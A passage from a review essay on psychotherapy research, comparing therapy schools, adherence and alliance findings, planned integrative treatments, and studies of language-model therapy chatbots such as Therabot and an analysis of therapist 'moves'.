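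CBT's lead is small, at 0.19 on the patient's main symptoms at the end of treatment and 0.17 at least six months later. It had no reliable lead on other symptoms or general functioning. Sanders uses 0.24 as the smallest difference an individual patient is likely to notice, though smaller differences could still matter to a national health service. Sanders calculates that an effect of 0.20 means roughly one more good outcome for every nine patients who get the better treatment instead of the other.

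The quality of the trials also limits what they can show. Sanders rated 88% of them at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and fewer than 2% at low risk. Nearly two-thirds of the comparisons were between treatments from the same school, so there is much less evidence about differences between schools.

### Anxiety disorders and humanistic therapy

Claims that one school is better often concern anxiety. Sanders lists two meta-analyses of CBT for anxiety, from 2013 and 2014, that reached opposite conclusions about whether CBT works better than other therapies. In Sanders's own data, the average gap between two treatments, ignoring which did better, was 0.29 for anxiety disorders, 0.30 for trauma and 0.19 for depression. But in trials that compared different schools, the disorder did not predict the size of the gap. The choice of technique may therefore matter more for anxiety than the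 choice of school. For example, Sanders classifies both exposure and relaxation as CBT, although they are very different treatments.

*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, including the person-centred and emotion-focused schools, with other kinds. In studies of anxiety disorders, the other therapies were ahead by about 0.56 on symptoms at the end of treatment, compared with 0.16 in the remaining studies. CBT was ahead of humanistic therapies by about 0.28, but humanistic therapies were ahead of non-CBT therapies by about 0.36.

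These results are less certain than they look. The researchers had not planned to test the effects of anxiety or CBT, and they ran dozens of comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. Most of the studies came from teams that favoured the competing therapy, and only about half of the humanistic treatments met the standard for a bona fide therapy. In studies by teams with no clear preference against humanistic therapy, its disadvantage at follow-up was 0.16 instead of 0.37. However, neither the teams' preferences nor the quality of the humanistic treatment reliably changed the results for symptoms at the end of treatment. An earlier meta-analysis that Schünemann and colleagues cite found no overall difference between humanistic and other therapies, but an advantage of 0.13 for CBT.

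A developer choosing a single school to imitate therefore has little reason to expect the choice to affect outcomes much, except perhaps for anxiety. Whether the model should then keep strictly to that school is a separate question.

### Do patients do better when therapists keep to the method?

Studies of adherence usually report the correlation, *r*, between raters' adherence scores and patients' improvement. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in outcomes that is associated with adherence.

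*Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, Derubeis and Barber, 2010) pooled 36 studies and found that neither adherence nor competence correlated significantly with outcome. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) updated that work with 62 studies of adults. Its analyses covered 8,210 patients, some counted more than once. *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis of the relationship between adherence, competence* (Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar, 2019) covered 35 studies of children and adolescents. Asterisks in the table mark correlations that differ significantly from zero.

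| Meta-analysis | Adherence | Competence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.07 | – |
| Power and colleagues, ordinary analyses | 0.06 | 0.17* | 0.15* |
| Power and colleagues, allowing for differences between therapists | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.23* |
| Collyer and colleagues | 0.096* | 0.026 | 0.06 |

Power and colleagues separated the two kinds of analysis because some therapists get better results than others with all their patients, perhaps because they are warmer. An ordinary analysis could mistake the effect of that warmth for an effect of competence at CBT. The correlation for competence almost disappears in analyses that allow for such differences. But those analyses included only 517 patients, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.15 and 0.21, a range that includes the 0.17 found in the ordinary analyses.

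The results for integrity are the most relevant to whether therapists should keep to one school, because integrity is supposed to include avoiding techniques from other treatments. These results are encouraging, but they come from only four samples in one analysis and three in the other. Some of the studies also used "integrity" to mean a combined score for adherence and competence, without checking whether therapists borrowed from other treatments. Collyer and colleagues' integrity figure, which was not significant, is a combined score of this kind. The evidence therefore doesn't show that avoiding techniques from other treatments helps patients.

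Later papers disagree about how to read Collyer and colleagues' result for adherence, a correlation of 0.096 that Schünemann and colleagues quote as *d* = 0.096. A correlation of that size corresponds to a *d* of about 0.19. The relationship is still weak, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. It may also be overestimated, since studies that find a link are more likely to be published. Correcting for moderate publication bias lowers the correlation to 0.07, and assuming severe bias makes it negative.

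Competence may matter more in CBT than in other therapies. Power and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of seven CBT studies, in which competence correlated with outcome at 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. In their own data, the correlation was strongest for cognitive therapy and negative for emotion-focused therapy. They suggest that CBT therapists have more techniques to get right, though the CBT studies also tended to treat different problems than the emotion-focused therapy studies did.

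Most of this research took place in clinical trials or training programmes, but *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) reports on 85 patients at two public clinics in Stockholm. Raters scored each therapist's adherence from a recording of the fifth session, and patients and therapists gave their own ratings after treatment. To measure competence, the researchers had every therapist treat the same fictional patient in a role-play. Patients improved substantially, but neither adherence nor competence predicted who improved more. However, a study of 85 patients can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or higher.

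### The working relationship

The relationship between therapist and patient, called the alliance, predicts outcomes better than adherence does. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation was similar whether patients, therapists or observers rated the alliance, and it held across schools of therapy.

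A good alliance between patient and therapist may be partly a result of improvement, since patients who feel better have more reason to like their therapist. In *Psychotherapy Works*, Flückiger and colleagues report data from 17 studies showing that early in treatment, a better alliance predicted fewer symptoms by the next session, and fewer symptoms predicted a better alliance. How ill patients were at the start doesn't fully explain the link either. In 66 studies that calculated the correlation between alliance and outcome both ways, adjusting for patients' initial characteristics lowered it only from 0.25 to 0.22.

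The alliance depends on method as well as warmth. The psychologist Edward Bordin's widely used definition of it has three parts: the bond between therapist and patient, agreement about the goals of therapy, and agreement about the tasks that will achieve them. A patient can't agree to a task without some idea of what it is for.

Flückiger and colleagues illustrate this with the fifth session of a CBT treatment for anxiety. The client had agreed to keep a diary of situations and thoughts, but now calls it "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks what seems silly about it, without insisting on the diary or abandoning it, and learns that the client is afraid of what an honest diary might reveal. A model that switches schools at this point might ask a good question about the client's childhood and never mention the diary again. Its reply could be just as warm, but it and the client would no longer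 have an agreed task.

### How a real effect can disappear from the correlations

Therapists in trials often differ too little in adherence to show what difference it makes, because trial organisers train and supervise them and check recordings of their sessions. In *Adherence, Competence, and Alliance as Predictors of Long-term Outcomes*, a study of anxious young people, every therapist scored above the minimum for adequate adherence and competence.

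Suppose adherence and outcome correlate at 0.30 across all therapists. If a trial includes only therapists whose adherence has a third of the usual standard deviation, the standard formula for a restricted range gives a correlation of 0.10. If half the variance in the adherence ratings is measurement error, the correlation falls further, to about 0.07. Results like those in the table could therefore come from a moderately strong relationship.

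The link between therapists' competence and outcomes may be clearer at the extremes than on average. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes research by Branson and colleagues, who found no consistent relationship between competence and outcome in CBT, although the most competent 10% of therapists had better outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst.

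Good therapists also adapt treatment to the patient. Suppose mildly anxious patients need two exposure exercises and severely anxious patients need six. If therapists give every patient the right number, both groups might improve by ten points. The number of exercises then wouldn't predict improvement, even though nobody would have improved without them. If the severely anxious patients improved slightly less, more exercises would correlate with worse outcomes, and the technique would look harmful.

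The best level of adherence may also lie in the middle. Suppose patients improve by four points with low adherence, eight with moderate adherence and four with high adherence. With equal numbers of patients at each level, the correlation between adherence and improvement is zero. Collyer and colleagues cite a study that found such a curved relationship, perhaps because rigid therapists can't respond to individual needs. They also cite a review of health promotion and prevention programmes, in which results did not necessarily improve further once staff had delivered about 60% to 80% of the programme.

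The effect of adherence can also depend on the patient. In one study that Collyer and colleagues describe, patients with little motivation did worse when their therapist kept closely to the method, while adherence made no difference for highly motivated patients.

Even a careful rating of adherence may combine helpful and harmful techniques in a single score, which hides their different effects. In Collyer and colleagues' example from group counselling for young people, encouragement reduced anxiety, and self-disclosure improved social competence, but challenging the young people worsened their aggression and school results. Raters also hear only part of the treatment. The studies in Power and colleagues' review rated about a third of sessions on average.

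Researchers may soon be able to rate far more therapy sessions by using language models. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (2026) used them to assess 1,573 sessions. Larger samples would make weak relationships easier to detect, but therapists would still adjust their methods to their patients. Researchers need to vary a technique deliberately to separate its effect from the reasons for using it.

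None of this proves that technique matters. Webb and colleagues accept that adherence and competence may have little influence on symptoms in the treatments they reviewed. But the therapists in these studies varied much less than other therapists or pooled models might. A model that switches schools at random would probably fall well outside the range the studies covered.

### What an incoherent blend might lack

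The contextual model gives less support to incoherent therapy than the Dodo's verdict suggests. Besides a believable explanation and healthy actions, the version that *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes requires that the client accept the explanation, that the therapist believe in the treatment, and that the client believe the therapist understands them and can help. Many schools can meet these conditions, but a random mixture of them might not.

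Suppose that in the third session, the therapist tells the woman whose sister didn't ring that a belief is keeping her depressed. She agrees to write down every time she thinks that people get tired of her. In the fourth session, the therapist explains that she is repeating an old conflict with her mother and doesn't ask about the record. In the fifth, the therapist only reflects her feelings. She may find each conversation kind and each explanation believable, but she no longer knows what is supposed to be wrong or what she should do about it, and she has learned that homework doesn't matter.

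The contextual model predicts that a patient given two conflicting theories may keep her relationship with the therapist, but she will have less reason to expect change and won't begin healthy action. The trials of bona fide therapies don't test this prediction. Patients who saw college professors in the Vanderbilt study improved without any school's method, but a warm listener who offers no theory differs from a therapist who offers two conflicting ones.

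*What Is the Common Ground for Modern Psychotherapy?* reports a discussion in which Wampold and three other prominent psychotherapy researchers, Jacques Barber, Stefan Hofmann and Paul Salkovskis, agreed that the field should rely less on schools and pay more attention to what works across them. A therapist who follows this advice still needs to explain to each patient why a particular exercise should help.

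Sanders's meta-analysis offers one hint that mixing techniques may worsen outcomes. On patients' main symptoms at the end of treatment, CBT outperformed integrative therapies by an effect size of 0.42, its largest advantage over any type of therapy. A random CBT patient would have a 62% chance of doing better than a random patient from the integrative group. One explanation Sanders considers is that integrative therapies may give patients a less cohesive rationale, which would weaken their expectations and their agreement about tasks.

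The comparison rests on only 11 trials. When Sanders adjusted for the disorder, the researchers' preferences and the quality of the trial, the type of therapy no longer reliably predicted the size of CBT's lead. Sanders sorted treatments by the techniques they contained rather than by their names, so the integrative group includes both cognitive analytic therapy, whose designers set out to combine two schools, and supportive-expressive therapy, whose designers meant it to be psychodynamic. Sanders speculates that treatments like supportive-expressive therapy may include generic techniques added without a clear purpose, while designers who deliberately combine schools may choose techniques more carefully.

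## Is a planned combination different from an unplanned one?

One therapist may follow a theory about when to mix schools, while another mixes them out of habit. Sanders suspected that this difference matters. No trial has randomly assigned patients to a statistical average of schools, or to a therapist who switches between schools by chance, so nobody has tested the idea directly. Researchers have compared planned combinations with single treatments and with clinicians' usual practice. The closest comparison comes from mental health services for children, where some clinicians used a flowchart to combine techniques, some followed one manual at a time and some worked as they always had.

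### What holds a combination together

Psychologists recognise four ways to combine schools. *Everybody has won and all must have prices* (Babl, 2018) takes these from a classification by John Norcross.

In technical eclecticism, the therapist looks for the technique with the best record among patients most like this one, whatever theory it came from. For the woman whose sister didn't ring, that might be a thought record. This is stricter than everyday eclectic practice because the therapist combines techniques based on evidence about their results. It also differs from behaviour cloning, which reproduces what therapists did in similar cases whether or not it helped.

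In common factors integration, the therapist chooses the techniques that best provide the elements most schools of therapy share. A thought record and a chair exercise would work equally well here, as long as the woman believed in whichever one the therapist chose and was willing to do it.

Theoretical integration merges two or more theories into a new one, which then determines the techniques. A therapist using such a theory might conclude that the woman learned to expect rejection from her mother, and that this expectation now shapes how she interprets her sister's silence. Asking about her mother and testing the thought would then be two steps in treating the same problem.

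In assimilative integration, the therapist keeps one school as a base and borrows techniques from others. The base school's theory makes the combination coherent. A CBT therapist might use the empty chair to bring out the woman's self-critical thoughts, then examine the evidence for them. Babl cites the psychologist Stanley Messer's warning that a technique may mean something different in its new setting, so therapists can't assume that it still works. For example, a CBT therapist who uses chair work to collect thoughts for testing may never help her develop the self-compassion that chair work was meant to build.

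Krupnik (2019), in *Bayesian Approach to Psychotherapy Integration*, observes that therapists may add new elements by trial and error and look for a justification afterwards. Krupnik also sees no evidence that integrative therapies work better than single-school ones, and thinks their main promise is that they can adapt to different patients.

### A plan for each patient

A plan can also come from an explanation of one patient's problems, known as a case formulation. *Four Versions of Transtheoretical Stances, and the Bernese View* (Caspar and Berger, 2024) describes a method called Plan Analysis, in which the therapist asks what purpose each of the patient's behaviours might serve. One patient may become depressed after avoiding anxiety by staying at home for two years. Another's depression may serve to postpone a painful decision about whether to come out as gay in a hostile environment.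 Both patients have the same diagnosis, but their formulations call for different techniques.

An early trial in Bern tested whether the kind of formulation matters. One group of therapists based a broad form of behaviour therapy on Plan Analysis, and another based it on a traditional behavioural formulation. A third group practised client-centred therapy without an explicit formulation. Therapists could choose any procedures that fitted their understanding of the patient.

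Video recordings showed that the Plan Analysis group used by far the widest range of techniques, including some from psychodynamic and Gestalt therapy. Their patients did better on some outcomes but not consistently, while patients, therapists and observers all judged the therapy process much more favourably. This suggests that variety needn't harm patients if an explanation of their problems guides it. However, Caspar helped develop the method and run the trial, and Caspar and Berger's summary gives no effect sizes.

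They also warn that flexibility improves the chances of success "unless the therapist fails in mastering the complexity". They describe a poll of 78 CBT trainees in which supervisors suggested techniques from other schools even more often than concepts from those schools. A trainee can therefore learn a technique without the theory that explains when to use it.

Some of the reasons for a combination may never become explicit. Heer, Stähli and colleagues (2022) interviewed novice therapists about the implicit rules of thumb they use, in *How do novice therapists manage the process of assimilative integration?*

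### Adding emotion-focused techniques to CBT

*The impact of integrating emotion focused components into psychological therapy* (Caspar, Berger and colleagues, 2023) tested assimilative integration in Bern. The study randomly assigned 104 patients with anxiety, depression or adjustment disorders to one of two treatments. Both built on the clinic's usual CBT, which already draws on other schools and relies on case formulations. The 38 therapists chose which treatment to deliver.

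One group of therapists added four elements of emotion-focused therapy: empathy, work with two chairs, work with an empty chair, and focusing, in which patients attend to the bodily side of a vague feeling. Emotion-focused therapy has its own rules for when to use them. Babl and colleagues explain that therapists look for "markers" in what the patient says and does. For example, therapists use two chairs when a patient is harshly self-critical and an empty chair when a patient has unfinished business with another person.

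The other group added ideas from self-regulation theory, which describes how people notice and reduce the gap between their situation and their goals. According to *«Nichts ist so beständig wie der Wandel»* (Heer, 2022), the researchers included this group to control for unspecific effects of treatment. Without it, an advantage for the emotion-focused group might have come from the therapists having extra training rather than from the content of that training.

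Caspar and colleagues expected the emotion-focused group to change more, especially in the long run. Their main measure was the severity of symptoms a year after treatment, and they also measured interpersonal problems and quality of life. They found no significant differences between the groups. They suggest three explanations:

- The usual treatment was already very effective and hard to improve on.
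- The training was too short to affect results.
- Patients benefited from the work on emotions, but the therapists' difficulties with the new techniques cancelled out the gain.

Babl's check of 20 of these therapies found that the addition was small. Raters watched four sessions from each therapy and timed the techniques. Emotion-focused techniques took up 24% of session time in the group that added them, but over half of that was empathy, which therapists of every school use. Focusing and chair work together took up about 12% of session time, or six minutes of a 50-minute session. Self-regulation techniques took up 19% of session time in the other group, although raters agreed much less about those.

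Both groups combined ideas according to a plan, so their similar results don't show whether planning helps. In *A randomized-controlled trial of cognitive–behavioral therapy for depression with integrated techniques*, grosse Holtforth, Krieger and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 149 depressed outpatients to up to 22 sessions of either standard CBT or CBT combined with emotion-focused techniques and exposure. Depression scores fell by 1.95 standard deviations with standard CBT and 1.77 with the combination. The difference between the two treatments wasn't significant then or a year later.

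Babl describes a similar outcome for generalised anxiety disorder. Newman and colleagues gave two groups CBT, adding emotion-focused and interpersonal techniques for one and supportive listening for the other. The groups did equally well at the end of treatment and two years later.

These trials give no sign that a planned addition from another school improves CBT or does serious harm, but they could have missed a moderate effect. If CBT's true lead over integrative therapies were 0.42 standard deviations, as Sanders found, a simple comparison of two groups totalling 149 patients would miss it about a quarter of the time.

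### Flowcharts, manuals and usual care

Weisz, Chorpita and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Standard and Modular Designs for Psychotherapy*, came closer to isolating the effect of a plan. They worked with 174 children aged 7 to 13 who had sought help for anxiety, depression or disruptive behaviour at clinics in Massachusetts and Hawaii. The children met the criteria for 2.7 disorders on average, so a manual for a single disorder rarely fit perfectly. The researchers randomly assigned 84 clinicians to work in one of three ways.

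Clinicians in the standard group learned three established manuals, one for each type of problem, and followed the sessions in the prescribed order. Clinicians in the modular group used MATCH, which divides the same procedures into separate modules. Its flowchart gives a suggested order and the conditions for departing from it. If a depressed child's disruptive behaviour interferes with treatment, for example, the therapist may teach the parents to manage it, then go back to treating the depression.

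The third group of clinicians provided usual care, with whatever procedures they normally used and believed to be effective. This was the closest the trial came to an unplanned combination, although these clinicians still chose their techniques for each child.

Children in the modular group improved faster on several measures than those in the other two groups. After treatment, they also had fewer diagnoses than children in usual care. The standard manuals did no better than usual care. The modular and standard groups used the same procedures and had the same six days of training and weekly consultations, so the modular group's advantage probably came from the freedom to choose and reorder the procedures. Usual care also differed in training and supervision, so a comparison with it can't isolate the effect of planning.

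Later trials have given mixed results, according to the introduction to *The modular approach to therapy for youths* (Hukkelberg, Torsheim and colleagues, 2024), which reports their own trial in Norway.

| Trial of MATCH | Ages | Compared with | Did MATCH do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts and Hawaii | 7–13 | Standard manuals and usual care | Yes, against both |
| Second US trial | 5–15 | Several evidence-based treatments | Yes |
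| Later US trial | 6–16 | Usual care | No clear advantage |
| New Zealand | 7–15 | Usual care | No clear advantage |
| Norway | 6–14 | Usual care | No clear advantage |

*Optimising Evidence-Based Psychological Treatment for the Mental Health Needs of Children* points out that the developers of MATCH ran both successful trials. But John Weisz, one of the developers, also led the unsuccessful US trial and took part in the Norwegian one, so their involvement can't fully explain the difference in results.

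Hukkelberg and colleagues offer another explanation, that usual care may already contain much of what is in MATCH. Their coders watched recordings of sessions, divided into five-minute segments. The content matched the MATCH manual 75% of the time in the MATCH group and 54% in usual care. In New Zealand, the figure for usual care was 57%. The two Norwegian groups used similar numbers of MATCH techniques per session for anxiety and depression, but for conduct problems the MATCH group used 4.3 per session and the usual care group used 1.7.

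If the techniques were largely the same, the Norwegian trial comes close to comparing an explicit plan with clinicians' own judgement, and the plan brought no clear benefit. But the evidence is weak. Only 121 children took part, many families didn't complete all the questionnaires, and the results differed by measure. Parents' ratings of their child's main problems improved somewhat more with MATCH, while scores for anxiety and depression on a standard checklist improved more in usual care.

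Even the successful trials don't show what happens when theories conflict. All three manuals behind MATCH are cognitive behavioural or behavioural, so a child who moves between modules doesn't hear incompatible explanations. A model trained on psychodynamic and CBT transcripts could easily give a patient explanations that contradict each other.

### Does structure narrow the gap between therapists?

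A plan may matter more for some therapists than for others. Mehta, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, reanalysed an Amsterdam trial that randomly assigned depressed adults to CBT or psychodynamic therapy. The CBT manual set out the content of each session, while the psychodynamic manual gave principles and left therapists to apply them. The two therapies had similar average results. The reanalysis used data from 254 patients and 59 therapists to estimate how much of the variation in patients' outcomes was associated with which therapist they saw.

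| Outcome | Flexible psychodynamic therapy | Structured CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Depression rated by clinicians | 16% | 2% |
| Depression rated by patients | 16% | 6% |
| General distress rated by patients | 10% | 4% |

Suppose one therapist is a standard deviation better than average and another is a standard deviation worse. If therapists account for 16% of the variation in patients' outcomes, these two therapists' patients differ by 0.8 standard deviations on average. At 2%, the gap is only 0.28.

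Mehta and colleagues suggest that structure may improve weaker therapists' results by helping them give every patient a convincing rationale. It may also worsen the best therapists' results by limiting how freely they adapt. Because the two treatments had similar average results, any gain for the weaker therapists' patients would have to be offset by a loss for the stronger therapists' patients.

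The study can't establish that structure caused the difference. Only the gap in clinicians' ratings of depression was statistically significant. Therapists treated just over four patients each on average, and no therapist in the analysis delivered both treatments. About two-thirds of the psychodynamic therapists were psychiatrists or psychiatrists in training, while all the CBT therapists were psychologists. Psychodynamic therapy also relies more on the relationship between patient and therapist, so individual therapists could matter more, however detailed the manual.

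If the floor-and-ceiling explanation is right, the value of a fixed plan depends on how well a therapist can judge when to depart from it. The same would apply to a model. A model that departs from a plan at the wrong moments would do better to follow it, even if the best therapists in its training data did well by improvising.

### When departing from the method helps

Several studies suggest that good therapists vary how closely they follow their school. Goldman, Hilsenroth and others, cited by Mehta and colleagues, studied CBT techniques in short-term psychodynamic therapy and found that the therapeutic process was better when a therapist was more flexible with a particular patient. Katz, Hilsenroth and others found that patients in psychodynamic treatment for depression improved more when their therapist was more flexible with them. Flexibility in this research included using techniques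 that a strict follower of the manual would consider irrelevant or even forbidden.

Babl reports that Owen and Hilsenroth found patients did better when their therapist's adherence varied more between sessions. The meta-analyses of adherence could miss this, because a therapist who usually follows the method but sometimes leaves it can have the same average adherence as one who follows it moderately all the time.

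The right amount of adherence may also depend on the relationship between therapist and patient. Babl cites a study by Barber and colleagues of drug counselling, in which adherence made no difference to patients with a strong alliance. When the alliance was weak, patients did best with moderate adherence.

Hilsenroth took part in all three studies of flexibility, so other research groups need to repeat them. Improvement could also lead to flexibility, because a therapist may feel freer to experiment with a patient who is already improving.

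A measure of how much adherence varies also can't distinguish good judgement from chance. Suppose a CBT therapist sets aside the thought record in the fourth session because the patient's father has just died, and returns to it in the sixth. A model that switches schools at random might drop and resume the thought record in the same sessions. Both would receive the same score for flexibility. To separate judgement from chance, researchers could give one group of patients techniques chosen for their own needs, and give each patient in a second group the same sequence as someone in the first. Both groups would receive the same mixture of schools, but only the first group would receive treatment planned for them.

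## What kind of therapy do language models deliver?

Researchers at Dartmouth College have trained a therapy chatbot, Therabot, on three kinds of text in turn. They started in 2019 with posts from online support forums. Nicholas Jacobson, who directs the project, told the podcast Depresh Mode that forums had looked promising because cancer survivors who used them had better mental health. But when the researchers typed that they were depressed and asked what to do, the chatbot answered that it felt too depressed to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over. Some people on support forums describe despair and others comfort them. A model trained to continue their conversations learns to write as either, so it can answer a depressed user with a believable post from another depressed person.

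The second version learned from videos made to train psychotherapists. It answered the same question with "Mm hmm, go on", according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI*. Within about five exchanges, it usually traced the user's problems to a parent nobody had mentioned. The team judged about one reply in ten to be both acceptable and suited to the user.

Averaging can't explain these replies, because real therapists say both. In speech, "mm-hmm" encourages a patient to keep talking, but it is useless as an answer to a typed question. A comment about the patient's mother can be a good interpretation from a therapist who has heard a lot about her. The chatbot had apparently learned to make the comment without learning when to make it.

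For the third version, the team wrote the dialogues themselves. One expert described a patient's situation and wrote what the ideal chatbot would say, using treatments that had worked in trials. A second expert checked each dialogue before it entered the training data. More than 100 people spent over 100,000 hours on this work, and by mid-2022 about nine in ten replies met the team's standard.

The third dataset also pooled the work of many people, but they all wrote for the same imagined therapist. Therabot's history suggests that a shared standard matters more than the number of contributors. It doesn't prove this, because the new dialogues also suited text chat better than transcribed speech did, and language models improved a great deal between 2019 and 2022.

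Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* describes the training data as based on best practice in psychotherapy and CBT, so the shared standard was not a single treatment manual. Jacobson wanted the chatbot to treat related problems together, such as social anxiety and drinking at parties to calm it. Earlier digital treatments had a separate module for each disorder.

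### What the Therabot trial can show

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, including Jacobson, tested the third version in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted users every day to chat. They could then use it for another four weeks without prompts.

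Therabot users improved significantly more than people on the waiting list in all three groups, at both four and eight weeks. Users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% and anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. These figures compare users with their own starting points, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. Users spent an average of about six hours with the chatbot and rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice.

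The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it can't show which part of the treatment helped. The psychiatrist John Torous told The New York Times (reprinted in The Star) that ordinary ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, might have had similar effects. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists three explanations that the researchers offer: content based on proven therapies, access at any hour, and open-ended conversation. A chatbot that switched between schools of therapy at random would still have the last two. To find out whether method matters, researchers would need to give another group the same app and amount of contact, but with a model trained on a different mixture of therapies.

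Not every chatbot helps. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports a negative result for people who were pregnant or had recently given birth.

### Ten things a therapist can do in one turn

A trial can show that a chatbot helps without showing what it does. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) compares the replies of three general-purpose models with those of human therapists. It sorts what they do into ten kinds of action, or "moves", based on an existing list of 60 techniques from several schools of therapy. A single turn can contain more than one move. All eight authors work for Sword Health, a health company.

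Five licensed psychologists, none of whom had designed the categories, labelled 868 therapist turns from 19 human sessions. Their agreement averaged 0.63, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed well about questions (0.71) but poorly about when a therapist was challenging a belief (0.34) or encouraging change (0.19). A language model then labelled the rest of the material. It agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

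The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. In the first test, each model read a real session up to the point where the therapist was about to speak, then wrote the therapist's reply. In the second, each model led 40 whole sessions with a patient played by another model. The table shows the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

| Move | Human therapists | Models continuing a human session | Models leading a session |
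|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Reflecting or validating | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Practising a skill in the session | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Explaining how a problem or treatment works | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Planning a concrete step | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Challenging a belief | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Offering an interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Setting goals | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
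| Checking how the therapy is going | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Encouraging change | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

The models asked questions more than twice as often as the therapists whose sessions they were continuing. In one session, a client who had been avoiding a decision about pay rates agreed to work on it. The therapist started an exercise in which the client imagined having just announced the new rates. In 16 of 18 replies for the same moment, the models only asked another question, such as what the worst outcome would be.

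When the models led the sessions, they asked fewer questions and reflected much more. GPT changed the most, with its share of questions falling by about 35 percentage points. Skills practice almost disappeared. In the human sessions, the models had continued exercises the therapist had started but rarely started their own. A model that predicts each reply from the session so far would behave this way, because a half-finished exercise is strong evidence about what comes next.

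Some of the gap between models and humans probably comes from the study's methods. The researchers limited the models to two sentences and one action per reply, told them to dig into specifics, and warned them against sounding like "a therapist performing empathy". These instructions favour questions over reflections. The human sessions were spoken, and the labelling rules counted a lone "okay" as a reflection, so some of the reflections in the therapists' 56.6% may be brief acknowledgements like the "mm-hmm" that made the second Therabot useless.

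The models received the same instructions in both tests, so the instructions can't explain why the models behaved so differently. But the patients were different. The simulated ones wrote short text messages and were told to question every suggestion and keep the conversation going for at least 40 messages.

All the human sessions came from CBT and closely related therapies. Explaining the treatment and practising skills are central to CBT, so the models that led sessions left out much of what makes it distinctive. A psychodynamic therapist would mind this less, and might welcome the extra interpretations. But Baldo and colleagues didn't compare the models with therapists from other schools, so the results can't show whether the models were practising another recognisable method or none.

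### Giving the models a menu

Baldo and colleagues then turned the ten moves into tools. Before each reply, the model had to call the tool for at least one move, then write a reply that carried it out. For comparison, they also described the moves in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The table shows how far the models' use of each move differed from the therapists', in percentage points, averaged over the ten moves.

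| Model | No list of moves | List in the prompt | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.3 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| Average | 7.8 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

The tools nearly halved the average gap, while the list in the prompt barely changed it. With tools, the models continuing human sessions asked questions in 44% of turns, down from 64%, and reflected in 36%, up from 18%. They still explained things in only about 1% of turns.

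With tools, the models also chose the therapist's move more often at the same moment in the session. They had four tries at each turn. In 63% of cases with tools and 55% without, at least one try matched a move that most of the psychologists had seen in the therapist's actual reply. If a move counted when even one psychologist had seen it, the figures were 73% and 66%. These gains are real but modest, and four tries make matching fairly easy.

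Neither measure tests whether the moves add up to a plan. Their order and timing are better evidence of that. In one human session, the therapist discussed a concrete step before the halfway point, spent about 55 turns mainly asking questions, and returned to planning near the end, after the client had disclosed suicidal thoughts. In one of GLM's sessions, the model asked for one small plan after another from the halfway point on. Baldo and colleagues offer these sessions as illustrations and didn't link any pattern of moves to patients' recovery.

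### Replies that readers like

Language models do well when people judge single replies. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT with 13 mental health professionals. The researchers wrote 18 short scenes from couple therapy for the therapists and ChatGPT to answer. The therapists knew about the contest when they replied. Other therapists in the group voted for the best human reply to each scene, and the research team chose the best of ChatGPT's.

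Then 830 people in the United States read the replies without knowing who had written them. They correctly identified 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's, when guessing would give 50%. They also rated each reply on five statements about common factors, such as whether the therapist understood the speaker and whether the reply was something a good therapist would say. ChatGPT scored 27.7 on average and the therapists 26.1, on a scale from 5 to 35.

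Hatch and colleagues call this a large difference, with an effect size of 1.63, but it is only 1.6 points. Readers' beliefs about the author made more difference. Replies they attributed to a therapist scored 5.7 points higher than those they attributed to ChatGPT, whoever wrote them. This may be prejudice against machines, or readers may have assumed that the replies they liked came from a person. ChatGPT's replies were also nearly twice as long. Software rated them as more empathic and connecting, but neither difference was reliable after the researchers adjusted for length and types of words.

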